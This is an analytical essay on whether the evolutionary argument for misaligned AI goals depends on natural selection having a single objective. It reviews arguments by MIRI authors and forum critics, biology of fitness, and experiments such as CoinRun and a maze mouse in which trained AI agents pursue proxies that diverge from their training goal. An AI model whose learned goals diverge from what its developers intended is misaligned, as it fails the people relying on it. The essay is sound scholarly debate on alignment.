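# Does the natural selection argument for misaligned AI goals need a single training objective?

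## What is the natural selection argument, and what would it mean for an objective to be single?

The natural selection argument uses human evolution to predict what goals artificial intelligence (AI) systems will have. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet hardly anyone tries to leave as many copies of their genes as possible, and many people use contraception. Some writers on AI risk infer that an AI model will likewise fail to adopt the objective its developers train it on. The best known of them are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, who devoted a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to the argument. It has since spread well beyond them. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a text on neural networks, gives humans as the famous example of the problem.

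Proponents usually describe natural selection as having had one objective, and some critics deny that it had. Developers train today's models on more than one thing. Whether these points affect the argument depends on what "one objective" means and on which step of the argument needs a single objective.

### The vocabulary

Current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these automatically. In each of many steps, the network produces an output, a formula scores it, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. What a process like this scores and favours is its *outer objective*. The term also applies to natural selection, whose outer objective, according to the argument's proponents, was inclusive fitness.

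*Inclusive fitness* measures how much an organism spreads its genes through its effects on its own reproduction and that of its relatives. Relatives count because they carry many of the same genes. Counting them helps biologists understand species in which some members never reproduce, which *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (Rubin, 2024) uses to introduce the subject. For example, a bird might raise one chick of its own and help its full sister raise two more than she would have raised alone. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the sister's extra chicks count at half weight, and the bird's inclusive fitness is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2.

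A *learned goal* is what the resulting organism or model pursues when it chooses actions. An organism or model *internalizes* the outer objective when it comes to pursue that objective for its own sake, including in new situations. Producing good results is not enough. For example, a bacterium spreads its genes extremely well but has internalized nothing, because it has essentially no goals.

The human taste for sweet food shows how a learned goal can diverge from an outer objective. Our ancestors were foragers who burned a lot of energy and could not count on their next meal. Ahlstrom and colleagues (2017) write that selection under those conditions probably produced a preference for foods high in fat, sugar and calories, along with the capacity to store the surplus as body fat. Sweetness was a *proxy*, something that correlates with the outer objective during selection or training but may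 not do so later. The correlation broke down when people learned to manufacture sweets. Sex is the other standard example. For most of human history sex often led to children, but contraception broke that link without changing the desire. Manufactured sweets and contraception are both cases of *distribution shift*, a change between the situations met in selection or training and those met later.

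The same thing can happen to a program. The *IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game called CoinRun and always put the coin at the end of the level. When they later placed the coin at random, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. More generally, let R be the outer objective and G some learned goal. Training compares candidates only in the situations that come up during training. If acting on G scores as well as acting on R in those situations, the score gives no reason to prefer R, however much the two diverge in others.

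### The argument in its authors' words

The most compact version of the argument is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky that first appeared in 2022 as a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 16, Yudkowsky argues that even hard training on an exact loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training, does not give the AI an internal copy of that function that it keeps pursuing when its environment changes. His evidence is that "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness", which he calls the only case we know about. He also argues from theory that a real search has limited resources and settles on the first solutions that score well, and he expects those solutions not to have internalized the objective.

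The squirrel example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, helps show why the first solutions should be of that sort. A squirrel could in principle bury nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring, but it would need a brain with concepts of winter, food and mating, and of how they connect. Squirrels had to get through winters long before any of them could have had such a brain, whereas mutation could supply a slight urge to hide nuts right away. Similarly, wiring the taste of sugar to pleasure was a far smaller step for the genes than building in an idea of nutrition and wiring that to pleasure. So by the time humans could understand fitness, they already had a full set of desires, none of which referred to it. Yudkowsky had made the same point in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, with the example of sex, which gives people pleasure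 whether or not it will lead to reproduction.

In point 15 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that a fast gain in an AI's abilities will cause the conditions that had kept its behaviour acceptable to fail at about the same time. He compares this to human history. On his rough dates, modern humans rose over 50,000 years and began farming some 40,000 years in, and even farming did not immediately break the connection between their behaviour and fitness. Contraception and much other technology came later, very quickly compared with natural selection, and many of the conditions that had kept desire and fitness together then failed at about the same time.

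Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, named that moment the "sharp left turn", meaning the point at which an AI's abilities start to work far outside the situations it trained on, but its good behaviour does not carry over. Soares calls human evolution "the central analogy". Apes ate because they were hungry and could not reason about spreading their genes. Humans can, but they have not started eating for that reason. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and make them calculate fitness instead. Soares adds that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their desires with fitness maximization.

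The 2025 book tells this as a story in chapter 4, *You Don't Get What You Train For*. Two aliens look at early humans and try to predict what their descendants will want. One reasons that evolution selects only for fitness, so humans will care only about fitness and have sex only to produce offspring. The other predicts a collection of drives that were merely correlated with fitness. In the *IABIED Book Review*'s retelling, the second alien is right, because humans went on to eat sucralose, a sweetener without calories, and to have sex with contraception.

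Put together, these texts support the following argument.

1. Natural selection shaped humans on a single outer objective, inclusive fitness.
2. Humans did not internalize that objective. They pursue proxies for it, and go on pursuing them where the proxies and fitness have come apart.
3. Training an AI model resembles natural selection in the respects that led to this result.
4. Capable AI models will meet a large distribution shift, partly because their own abilities will open up new options.
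5. Therefore trained models will not internalize their outer objective. They will pursue proxies for it, and these will come apart from it.

Most of the published dispute is about premise 3, that training resembles natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* on the abstract ground that both processes blindly adjust a system's internals to get a required outward behaviour. They also list large differences. Natural selection had to fit everything it built into a genome of about 750 megabytes and could add only a handful of bits per generation, whereas gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters with every batch of text. They think these differences make an AI less likely to end up with anything like human friendship or honesty. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* draws the opposite conclusion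 from another difference, which is that developers choose the situations a model trains in, while nothing chose the situations early humans evolved in. Dog breeders make the same kind of choice as developers, and dogs turned out fairly well disposed to people.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The conclusion has a weak form and a much stronger one. The weak form is that learned goals *can* differ from the outer objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* claims only this much, on the grounds that the two have to agree only on the training data, so nothing guarantees that they coincide. Point 16 of *AGI Ruin*, read closely, also requires little more than the weak form. It explicitly argues against the assumption that enough training on a simple concept yields an AI perfectly aligned with that concept, and one counterexample is enough to refute an assumption of that form. Humans are a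 counterexample if premises 1 and 2 are true.

The strong conclusion is that learned goals *by default* differ *catastrophically*. "By default" means with methods like today's and without some new solution. Yudkowsky and Soares say the problem could be solved in principle. Yudkowsky sets a very high threshold for "catastrophically", and would accept a powerful and useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The book describes the preferences of a mature AI as "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

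The example of one species is not enough to get from the weak conclusion to the strong one, so proponents of the argument add further claims. One is that mismatches grow. Soares says in an interview on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that anyone watching early humans would have seen them eating mostly healthy food, with perhaps a hint of trouble when somebody found a honeycomb. The deviation became large only after fast food was invented. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that caring a great deal about having children, as many people do, is different from caring about fitness, although the two sound close. Parents would probably go on loving children who had given up their genomes altogether, and love and fitness can diverge more as we get further from the ancestral savanna.

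Another added claim is that wrong goals aren't corrected the way false beliefs are. False beliefs lead a model to make bad predictions, which lower its score, but a wrong goal doesn't lower the score if it happens to agree with the outer objective on every training case. In Soares's picture, many kinds of training lead to competence but leave the goal undetermined.

A third assumption is that the AI will push hard for some long-term outcome. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith disagrees with the book on this point. He thinks it quite plausible that current methods produce strange, inhuman motivations, and he accepts that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term values would leave a world roughly worthless by human standards. But in his view, developers need not build systems of that kind. An AI that follows instructions and reliably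 turns down chances to go rogue could be odd in many other ways and still be safe, much as an image classifier can make mistakes no human would make and still be good enough to use. Carlsmith can therefore accept much of the weak conclusion while doubting the strong one. Any claim about whether the argument needs a single objective has to specify which conclusion it concerns, because a consideration could matter a good deal to the strong conclusion without affecting the weak one.

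### Three senses of "single"

Proponents stress that natural selection had one objective. *AGI Ruin* says ancestral humans were optimized around "this one thing and nothing else" and describes the loss function as "very exact, very simple". *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* contrasts our mess of motivations with the "single, unified objective" that produced it, though a footnote on the same page grants that natural selection "is not a particularly simple or unified process". The two statements are compatible, since an untidy process can still have one objective, but they don't make clear what kind of unity the objective is supposed to have, and there are at least three kinds.

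An objective can be single in three senses. It can be *one number*, meaning that the process ranks every candidate on one scale, whatever goes into that scale. It can be *one standard constant over time*, meaning that the rule behind the ranking stays the same throughout. Or it can be *one kind of outcome*, meaning that everything the score counts is the same sort of thing. An objective is *unitary* in each sense it satisfies, and *plural* if it fails at least one.

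An objective can be a single number without measuring a single kind of outcome or staying constant during training. Suppose a developer scores a chatbot's answers from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, h, and harmlessness, s, and trains on the weighted sum 0.7h + 0.3s. A user asks about doses of a medicine. A full answer (h = 9, s = 4) scores 6.3 + 1.2 = 7.5, and a more guarded answer that leaves out some of the information (h = 6, s = 9) scores 4.2 + 2.7 = 6.9, so training favours the full answer. The objective is one number, but it combines two kinds of outcome. If the developer swaps the weights halfway through training, the full answer drops to 5.5 and the guarded one rises to 8.1, so training starts to favour the behaviour it had been discouraging. The objective is still one number at every moment, but the standard has changed.

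Other combinations are possible. A breeder who selects heavy rabbits for ten generations and light ones for the next ten uses one number and one kind of outcome, body weight, but changes the standard. A dog breeder who keeps every dog that no other dog beats on both speed and gentleness has a constant standard but no single number, because the standard doesn't specify how much speed a given amount of gentleness is worth.

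| Process | One number | Constant over time | One kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, fixed weights | yes | yes | no |
| Chatbot, weights swapped halfway | yes | no | no |
| Rabbits, first heavy and then light | yes | no | yes |
| Dogs unbeaten on both speed and gentleness | no | yes | no |

The last column is the hardest to settle, because it depends on how one describes the outcome. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist called Doomimir says that humans were optimized for only one thing. An optimist called Simplicia answers that one could equally say a dairy farmer breeds cows for fitness, since the cows the farmer prefers are the ones that leave calves. But we say that the farmer breeds for milk. By that standard, selection optimized humans for several kinds of outcome, namely mating, hunting, gathering, finding allies and avoiding disease.

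Having many *learned goals* does not imply that the outer objective was more than one. Everyone in this debate agrees that humans want many things, but a process that is single in all three senses could produce creatures with many goals. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) studies alignment with an evolutionary framework in which selection sets the weights of multiple objectives.

### Where singleness could matter

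The claim that selection had a single objective is explicit in Premise 1, and one could object that selection never had a single target. Premise 2 also depends on this claim, though less obviously, because saying that humans failed to internalize the objective requires a standard to judge them by. A couple who use contraception and dote on their one child clearly fail if the standard is the number of gene copies, but they are doing several of the things on Simplicia's list of what selection favoured.

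Premise 3, that training is like selection, could be weaker if one process has a single objective and the other has several, but only if that difference affects whether learning systems internalize what they train on. The numbered version also leaves out a step. Yudkowsky writes that *even* a very exact, very simple loss function did not produce a matching goal, from which a reader might infer that a complicated one would do worse.

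A plural training objective might weaken the inference, strengthen it, or make no difference. It might weaken the inference because humans would be a poor precedent if the process that produced them had one remote objective, while the process that produces models rewards many things separately, including some that developers want. It might strengthen the inference because a model can hardly adopt a target that has no definite content, and a shifting mixture of scores may not have any. Or it might make no difference, because a squirrel hides nuts as a result of an urge that was easy to find and worked well enough, and that explanation holds whether the process scored one thing or twenty.

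## If natural selection has no single objective, did humans fail to pursue anything?

Much of this debate took place on the forum LessWrong, whose introductory page *Evolution* also treats natural selection as having one objective, as MIRI does. The page describes evolution as having "a single clear criterion", relative reproductive fitness. Kaj Sotala disputes this in the LessWrong post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023, alternatively titled *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*). In his view, selection favours particular traits, which change over time, and fitness only measures how strongly selection favours them at a given time. If he is right, premise 1 is wrong as stated, and there is no standard for premise 2's claim that humans failed.

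### Breeding moths for colour

Sotala illustrates the point with a breeder who likes pale moths. One gene sets their colour, and every moth has two copies of it. The gene comes in two versions, or alleles, called B1 (light) and B2 (dark). Out of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of B1 and look light, 48 carry one of each and look intermediate, and 16 carry two copies of B2 and look dark. That makes 36 × 2 + 48 = 120 copies of B1 and 80 of B2.

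The breeder lets all 36 light moths breed, along with 36 of the intermediate ones and 8 of the dark ones, which happen to look pale enough. If each of these moths passes on 100 copies of the gene, the light ones contribute 3,600 copies of B1, the intermediate ones 1,800 copies of each allele, and the dark ones 800 copies of B2. An allele's fitness is the number of copies in the next generation divided by the number in this one:

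- B1: 5,400 / 120 = 45
- B2: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The light allele's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. Average fitness also rises, from 40 to about 41.9 a generation later if the moths mate at random and the breeder keeps to the same rule. But the breeder wanted light moths, not higher fitness, and the two fitness figures measure how much that preference helped B1. Sotala adds that whatever one selects for has the highest fitness by definition, and that the equations stay the same if birds do the selecting.

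Now suppose the breeder starts to prefer dark moths and reverses the rule. B2's fitness rises to about 41.6 and B1's drops to about 29.1. Average fitness falls to 33.1, then starts to rise again as the population gets darker. Something similar happened to the peppered moths of England. Most were light until factory smoke blackened some cities. Dark moths were then harder for birds to spot and became more common. When the pollution fell, light moths became the majority again.

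leogao, who commented under the post, agrees that calling fitness the objective is sloppy shorthand, but does not accept the step from the breeder to the birds. A breeder could pick the colour out of a hat and then arrange things so that moths of that colour reproduce. In the wild nobody picks a colour. The surroundings change, and whichever colour then helps moths survive and reproduce becomes more common. leogao concludes that survival and reproduction are closer to what selection optimizes than any rule about lightness. This seems right as far as predicting selection goes. Someone who thought that selection favoured pale moths as such would have had no reason to expect the dark ones.

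### How selection can lower average fitness

Selection can drive fitness down, so fitness would be a strange target for it. Sotala gives an example from a biology textbook. A population of bushes puts most of its energy into fruit. A few bushes then evolve trunks, shade their neighbours, and get more of the water and nutrients. A trunk takes energy to grow, but while trees are rare, they gain more from their weakened neighbours than they lose by growing trunks. They spread until every plant is a tree standing in the shade of other trees and still putting energy into its trunk, and they all produce less fruit than the bushes did.

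Some invented numbers make this exact. Let each plant compete with one randomly chosen neighbour, let offspring resemble their parent, and count the offspring that survive. Two short plants leave 4 each. A tall plant next to a short one leaves 5, and the short one leaves 1. Two tall plants leave 2 each. If a fraction t of the plants is tall, then:

- a tall plant leaves 5(1 − t) + 2t = 5 − 3t on average
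- a short plant leaves 4(1 − t) + t = 4 − 3t
- the whole population averages t(5 − 3t) + (1 − t)(4 − 3t) = 4 − 2t

| Share of tall plants | Tall plant | Short plant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Half | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Almost all | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A tall plant always leaves one more offspring than a short plant, so tallness spreads at every stage. As it spreads, the average number of offspring falls from 4 to 2. Selection alone causes this fall, because each type's fitness depends on how common the types are. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

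In the trees' case, selection at least keeps favouring the same trait, but Sotala also describes bacteria in which the favoured trait keeps changing. Some bacteria make both a poison and its antidote, and they kill off those that lack the antidote. Once only they remain, the poison has nothing left to kill but still takes energy to make, so bacteria that make only the antidote do better. Once these take over, the antidote is useless as well, and bacteria that make neither do better still. These have no defence against the poison, so bacteria that make both regain the advantage, and the cycle repeats.

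### What biologists conclude about maximization

Biologists disagree about whether natural selection maximizes fitness. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), the philosopher of biology Jonathan Birch quotes ecology textbooks that assume it does, and reports that most population geneticists, who study the mathematics of gene frequencies, doubt that this assumption can be justified. He separates claims about a population's average fitness from claims about individuals.

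The claim about average fitness is that selection pushes it upward and that evolution stops only at a maximum. This is true in simple models with a single gene, random mating, differences in survival only, and fitnesses that do not depend on how common each type is. It can fail without those conditions, and the trees violate the last one. In 1964 the geneticist Moran built a two-gene model in which average fitness fell even though fitness did not depend on frequency. This can happen because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so an allele that helped a parent may harm offspring that inherit it in a different combination.

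The claim about individuals is that evolution stops where every organism does what is best for its own fitness, given what the others are doing. Economists call such a state a Nash equilibrium. The trees fit this description. Where all the trees are tall, a short one would leave 1 offspring instead of 2, so each tree does as well as it can, although they would all do better if they were all short. But this claim has counterexamples too, such as the sickle-cell allele. People with one copy have some protection against malaria, people with two copies have sickle-cell disease, and people with none lack the protection. Two carriers can have children of all three kinds, so where malaria is common the population settles into a mixture in which many people do not have the fittest type. The biologist Hammerstein compares evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops like this one before a final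 stop where individuals do behave optimally. Birch points out that evolution reaches the final stop only if the environment stays the same for long enough and mutations arise that get around the genetic obstacle.

On the modern reading, R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", from 1930, covers only the part of the change in average fitness that would occur if each allele kept its present effect on fitness. This part equals the heritable variance in fitness divided by average fitness. Average fitness can therefore still fall, although the obvious reading of the theorem rules this out and so seems to favour maximization. When half the plants in the wood are tall, the fitnesses are 3.5 and 2.5, the average is 3 and the variance is 0.25, so the theorem gives a rise of 0.25 / 3, or about 0.08. In fact the average falls by about 0.17, because the share of tall plants rises to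 58% and the extra shade, which the theorem leaves out, lowers the average by 0.25. Birch objects to calling the positive part the effect of selection, since selection also causes changes of the kind the theorem ignores.

The biologist Alan Grafen defends a version of the individual claim. His "Formal Darwinism" project connects equations for gene frequencies to the mathematics of choosing the best strategy. If the connections hold, biologists can treat an organism as though it were trying to maximize its fitness. If they were too weak, Grafen writes, "I would say that Darwin was wrong" (quoted in Bourrat 2020, *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*). Bourrat also reports that the philosopher Samir Okasha thinks the project explains adaptation only to a limited extent. It does not apply to frequency-dependent selection, and it deals poorly with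 cases where genetic constraints lower fitness.

These gaps are large, because frequency dependence is common. Bourrat cites the biologist John Maynard Smith, who expected it wherever disease, predation, competition for resources or variable behaviour matters. Bourrat still hopes to restore the link between selection and adaptation by considering many local populations together over long periods, where fitness should depend much less on local frequencies. Birch is more pessimistic and concludes that neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's project establishes a biologically significant principle of maximization. He suggests that biologists look for principles that hold under stated conditions, then show that a particular trait evolved under those conditions.

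All of this concerns what selection achieves, whereas an outer objective is what a process scores. A process can score by a single standard without raising the average score. A teacher who grades on a curve uses one standard, rewarding students for beating one another, but the average grade stays the same however hard they all work. Selection among the trees likewise favours any plant that leaves more offspring than its rivals, even though the average number of offspring falls. So the arguments of Birch and Okasha count against the claim that selection maximizes fitness, but they do not show that selection had no single objective.

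Of the three senses of "unitary", *one number* fits natural selection best. At any moment in a given population, each allele has an average fitness, and selection favours the alleles with higher average fitness. Whether the objective was also *constant over time* and *one kind of outcome* depends on how we describe it. The rule "favour alleles that leave more copies than their rivals" applied to the peppered moths before, during and after the soot, and it counts only one kind of outcome. A rule specifying which colour to favour would have had to change twice. A list of everything selection has favoured, from camouflage to tree trunks, contains many kinds of outcome.

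### Sotala's objection

Sotala prefers the descriptions that mention traits, so he explains human behaviour differently from Yudkowsky and Soares. They say people use contraception because selection for fitness produced drives that later diverged from it. Sotala says people want many things because selection never consistently favoured any one thing. Both accounts predict that people will sometimes prefer other things to having children, so this behaviour alone doesn't show that humans diverged from an objective.

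He also denies that modern behaviour is much of a departure. Sexual desire alone was never enough to produce descendants, because infants die without care. Humans have separate desires for sex, for having children and for taking care of them, and all three persist. In a 2022 study he cites, 78% of respondents had children or wanted them.

Limiting family size is not new either. Drawing on the book *The Anthropology of Childhood*, Sotala describes infanticide among South American foragers. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have far fewer of them than neighbouring farmers, who rely on their labour. Sotala infers that selection gave people a set of desires and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. The economist Robin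 Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning modern societies to forager-like habits. If he is right, people still weigh their desires in the same way they always did.

Another commenter objected that infanticide is a bad substitute for contraception because pregnancy is dangerous and exhausting, which is why contraception has large effects wherever people introduce it. Sotala answered that he had not meant to call the two equivalent. Changed living conditions seem to pose a more serious difficulty. Forager parents who raised fewer children may well have seen more of them survive, since they had to carry and feed each one for years. A couple in a rich country could usually raise six to adulthood. If people still weigh their desires the same way, the result may once have been close to the best for their genes but is now far from it. This is what proponents of the natural selection argument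 mean when they say that a proxy has diverged from the outer objective.

### Drives that stay the same while their effects change

leogao's main reply is along these lines. Nobody, leogao says, claims that humans suddenly acquired new drives. The argument is that old drives persist while their consequences change, sometimes drastically.

Sotala replied with a distinction much like the one between the weak and strong conclusions. He accepts that a goal may have different effects when circumstances change, so we cannot count on training to give us what we intended. But he objects to using the human case as evidence that an AI will by default diverge catastrophically from what its developers wanted. He thinks that argument works only if evolution consistently optimized for "a single coherent thing".

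leogao replied that the weaker version was the whole argument and was already sufficient for the alarming conclusion, because abstract drives can lead to very different actions when the world changes. Blinking is at one end of a spectrum, since the drive, if there is one, simply is the behaviour. At the other end are the desire for knowledge, altruism and the fear of death, which leave it to the individual to work out what to do. For nearly all of history, nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people eradicated smallpox, with methods that no ancestor had ever used, out of curiosity, altruism and fear of death that had been there all along. In leogao's view this reasoning does not depend on whether the process that built the drives had a sole goal, or on whether its goal kept changing.

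Sotala answered that people from the distant past would have understood the campaign against smallpox, and might have cheered the doctors as heroes. An AI whose drives carried over to new situations in the same way might still behave acceptably.

They also disagreed about whether AI training has a steadier objective than evolution had. Sotala had contrasted evolution with training an AI to classify pictures, where developers keep the criterion fixed, and he expects such an AI to stick more closely to what it was trained for. leogao accepted this contrast for picture classifiers but not for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gets rewards, and especially not when several systems train against one another. leogao's example was AlphaGo, the Go program, which might learn a tactic early on because it beats weak opponents. Once the opponents learn to defend against it, the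 tactic no longer earns reward. Sotala replied that AlphaGo's reward was always for winning. For AlphaGo to be like the bacteria, he said, its trainers would have to reward it for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

But here he compares a trait of the bacteria, making poison, which is only sometimes favoured, with an outcome for AlphaGo, winning, which is always rewarded. If we compare traits, the early Go tactic resembles the poison, since it works for a while and then stops working. If we compare outcomes, out-reproducing rivals is favoured as consistently as winning. leogao made a similar point by comparing encircled territory on the board to having many children. The comparison therefore gives no reason to say that one process has a single objective and the other has several.

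A commenter who sided with Sotala unintentionally brought the two processes closer together. In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, each update to the parameters has roughly this form:

change in parameters = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

Reward here is a multiplier that controls how strongly the algorithm reinforces an action the system has already taken. Similarly, on Sotala's account, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait that already exists. The commenter concluded that people should look at which behaviours a process reinforced and stop asking about its "true" objective. This may be good advice, but it applies to both natural selection and training. If fitness can't be selection's objective because it is a measure of strength, then reward can't be training's objective for the same reason.

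### Can humans fall short on every measure at once?

Saying that a drive's consequences have changed for the worse still requires a standard to measure them by. One reply to Sotala gives an example where the choice of standard hardly matters. Some sperm donors have hundreds of children, and the commenter says that only an unusual urge to have many offspring sets them apart. Almost all other men pass up the opportunity, although donating might take less effort than they have put into some video games. The commenter puts the fitness they forgo at more than 10,000%.

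Sotala replied that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating. That explains why men lack the urge to donate, but they still leave far fewer offspring than they could, and a proponent of the natural selection argument would give the same explanation. Men could not all achieve the commenter's hundredfold gain, because sperm banks turn most applicants away, and if millions of men applied, they would compete for a limited number of recipients. For an individual man, however, the relevant comparison holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, as in the claim about individuals that Birch examines. Few men apply, and one whom a bank accepts can have far more offspring than he otherwise would.

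The case suggests a way to repair premise 2. Proponents do not have to say which measure of reproductive success was selection's objective if humans fall short on every plausible one. For example, a man with two children could donate sperm and have 50 more, each carrying half of his genes, without leaving his family or other relatives worse off.

| Measure | Without donating | With donating |
|---|---|---|
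| Own offspring | 2 | 52 |
| Gene copies, in full sets of his genes | 1 | 26 |
| Inclusive fitness | 2 | 52 |

Donating sperm does better in every row, so it also does better on any weighted sum of the rows with positive weights. Nobody has to choose one measure to compare it with not donating. Other choices are less clear. A woman might give up having one child of her own so that her sister can raise three more. She has 0 offspring instead of 1, but her inclusive fitness is 3 × ½ = 1.5 instead of 1, so whether she falls short depends on which measure we choose.

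In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares hopes it is uncontroversial that people regularly trade off inclusive fitness against other values. TurnTrout, a commenter on the essay, replied that the discussion under-defined inclusive fitness. The repair answers this objection for cases like sperm donation, because a man who doesn't donate falls short of maximizing his fitness under any definition.

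Someone can pursue a maximum and still fall short of it, just as a keen chess player can lose games. The example supports premise 2 because the men understand the option of donating sperm, could easily try it, and mostly aren't tempted. If they wanted as many offspring as possible as an end in itself, at least those who read about donors with hundreds of children should feel envious.

### Traits and species as alternative standards

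The three measures in the table all count an individual's offspring or genes. In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, peralice (2026) argues that proponents misunderstand what spreading a gene means. "Gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, and selection works on units of heredity. If it worked on stretches of DNA, organisms should fill their cells with spare copies of their genomes, which would take few resources. They don't, because extra DNA in a cell doesn't produce more individuals with a trait. On this account, people who want to pass on some of their traits but say they don't care about genes do want what selection favours. Most people also want a future with many people like themselves, and peralice calls humans "somewhat" aligned with the task of propagating their genes.

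This weakens one of Soares's examples, that parents would still love children who had given up their genomes. If the children kept their parents' traits in some other form, the parents would lose little by peralice's standard. The men who ignore sperm banks still fall short by that standard, since donor children inherit traits too. One reader commented that judging by the number of babies, humans are doing "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum". The reader thought that whether to call this aligned was a matter of interpretation, but would probably call an AI with the same relationship to its training signal misaligned.

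peralice also doubts that people with a much stronger wish to reproduce would have become more numerous. Our other interests led to industrial civilization, and the population exploded as a result. jacob_cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, goes further and judges evolution by the success of the species. If intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, he argues, we should find traces of clever species that died out, such as the ruins of elephant-like creatures' cities. We find nothing of the kind, and human intelligence enormously increased what he regards as evolution's utility.

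However, the size of the human population is a poor candidate for the outer objective. In the wood, selection favours tall plants at every stage, even as the average number of offspring falls by half. A process that selected for the size of the whole population would have kept the plants short. Selection among individuals depends on how well each type reproduces relative to its rivals, and the species may flourish or decline as a side effect. So humanity may have done very well while most people make little effort to do what selection favours.

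peralice's remaining objections do not turn on how many objectives selection had. The product of selection is a genome, which then has to build a brain, whereas the product of training is the model itself. No genome could guarantee that an adult will want something as abstract as fitness in every environment, so peralice thinks its absence in humans says very little about what training can do. peralice also compares the use of evolution as evidence today to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of past wars when there are reports from the war itself. Direct evidence about trained models, even if it is poor, should count for more. All the same, peralice accepts the weak conclusion.

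### Do humans match the list of selected traits?

A defender of Sotala can reply that the repair considers only reproductive measures, and that humans do have the traits that selection actually favoured. For instance, humans were selected to care about their children, and most do.

The match is less impressive if one compiles the list by looking at what humans want. A commenter under the post asked how this way of thinking could ever make a false prediction. For example, if the claim is that evolution selected people to have two eyeballs, anyone can check and find two. The same commenter then suggested that the substance of the claim might be that people in a very different environment still value the many things that selection led their ancestors to value. That could have been false, but it doesn't favor either side, because leogao accepts it and so do Yudkowsky and Soares, whose examples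 are all of old desires that persist.

A second problem is that splitting one objective into a list of traits leaves each trait as ambiguous as the original objective. Our ancestors' taste for sweet food led them to calories. Someone who drinks a diet soda succeeds if the entry on the list is "seeks sweetness" but fails if it is "gets enough calories". Selection favoured people who did both, because the two went together at the time, so the history of selection doesn't determine which one belongs on the list. Sex and reproduction raise the same problem.

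An experiment similar to the one with CoinRun came up in the thread. An AI-controlled mouse that had always found its cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went there after researchers moved the cheese. The commenter who had compared reward to a multiplier called this "a high degree of consistency", and the behavior is consistent with the list of reinforced movements. A developer who wanted the mouse to find cheese would still have a mouse that doesn't. The list is useful for predicting what the mouse will do next, but it doesn't show that the mouse does what anyone wanted.

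| Outer objective described as | Have modern humans pursued it? |
|---|---|
| An individual's offspring, gene copies or inclusive fitness | Far short of what is available |
| Spread of an individual's traits | Somewhat, but far short of what is available |
| Numbers of the species | Very successful, though few people aim at it |
| List of drives that selection favoured | Mostly yes |
| List of results that those drives used to bring about | Often not |

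Whether humans failed therefore depends on how selection is described. Humans can fail to pursue something even if selection had no constant target at the level of traits, and the sperm donation case shows such a failure without requiring a single objective. The size of the failure also depends on the description. A man who has two children but could have had 52 reaches about 4% of his possible number, yet he may be entirely normal by the list of drives. No common scale connects these results, so if selection is described as having several objectives, the claim that humans diverged is much easier to defend than the claim that they diverged enormously. Only the second claim lends much support to the strong conclusion about AI.

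## Would a single, constant objective have been internalized?

Even if natural selection had no single objective, theorists can model it as having one and work out which motives it would produce. Economists have done this with equations, and computer scientists with simulations. In their models the outer objective, such as surviving to reproduce or eating meals, is unitary in all three senses, but the creatures that do best want several things.

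### An appetite that makes up for bad estimates

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people care about anything except having successful descendants. In their model, an animal finds food and decides whether to eat it. The animal survives long enough to reproduce with probability p if it eats the food and q if it doesn't. The true gain from eating is Δ = p − q, which is negative if, say, the food is probably poisonous. Selection favours the animals that most often survive to reproduce, so an ideal animal would eat whenever Δ is above 0.

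A real animal can't observe Δ. It has clues about p and q, from which it forms an estimate of the gain, δ. Two numbers describe its motives. Success is worth 1 to it, and the act of eating is worth y, whatever happens afterwards. It therefore eats if

y + δ > 0

An animal with y = 0 has internalized the outer objective, because it eats only when it expects eating to help it succeed. An animal with a positive y also has an appetite.

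To find the best y, let m(t) be the average true gain over all the occasions on which the animal's estimate is t. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that m(t) never falls as t rises, so a higher estimate is never worse news about the food. An animal with appetite y eats whenever its estimate is above −y. Making y slightly larger changes its behaviour only where its estimate is almost exactly −y, because it used to refuse that food and now eats it. The average true gain on those occasions is m(−y). If m(−y) is positive, the larger appetite helps the animal, and if it is negative, the larger appetite harms it. The best y therefore satisfies

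m(−y) = 0

With this appetite, the animal is indifferent exactly where eating makes no difference, on average, to its chance of success.

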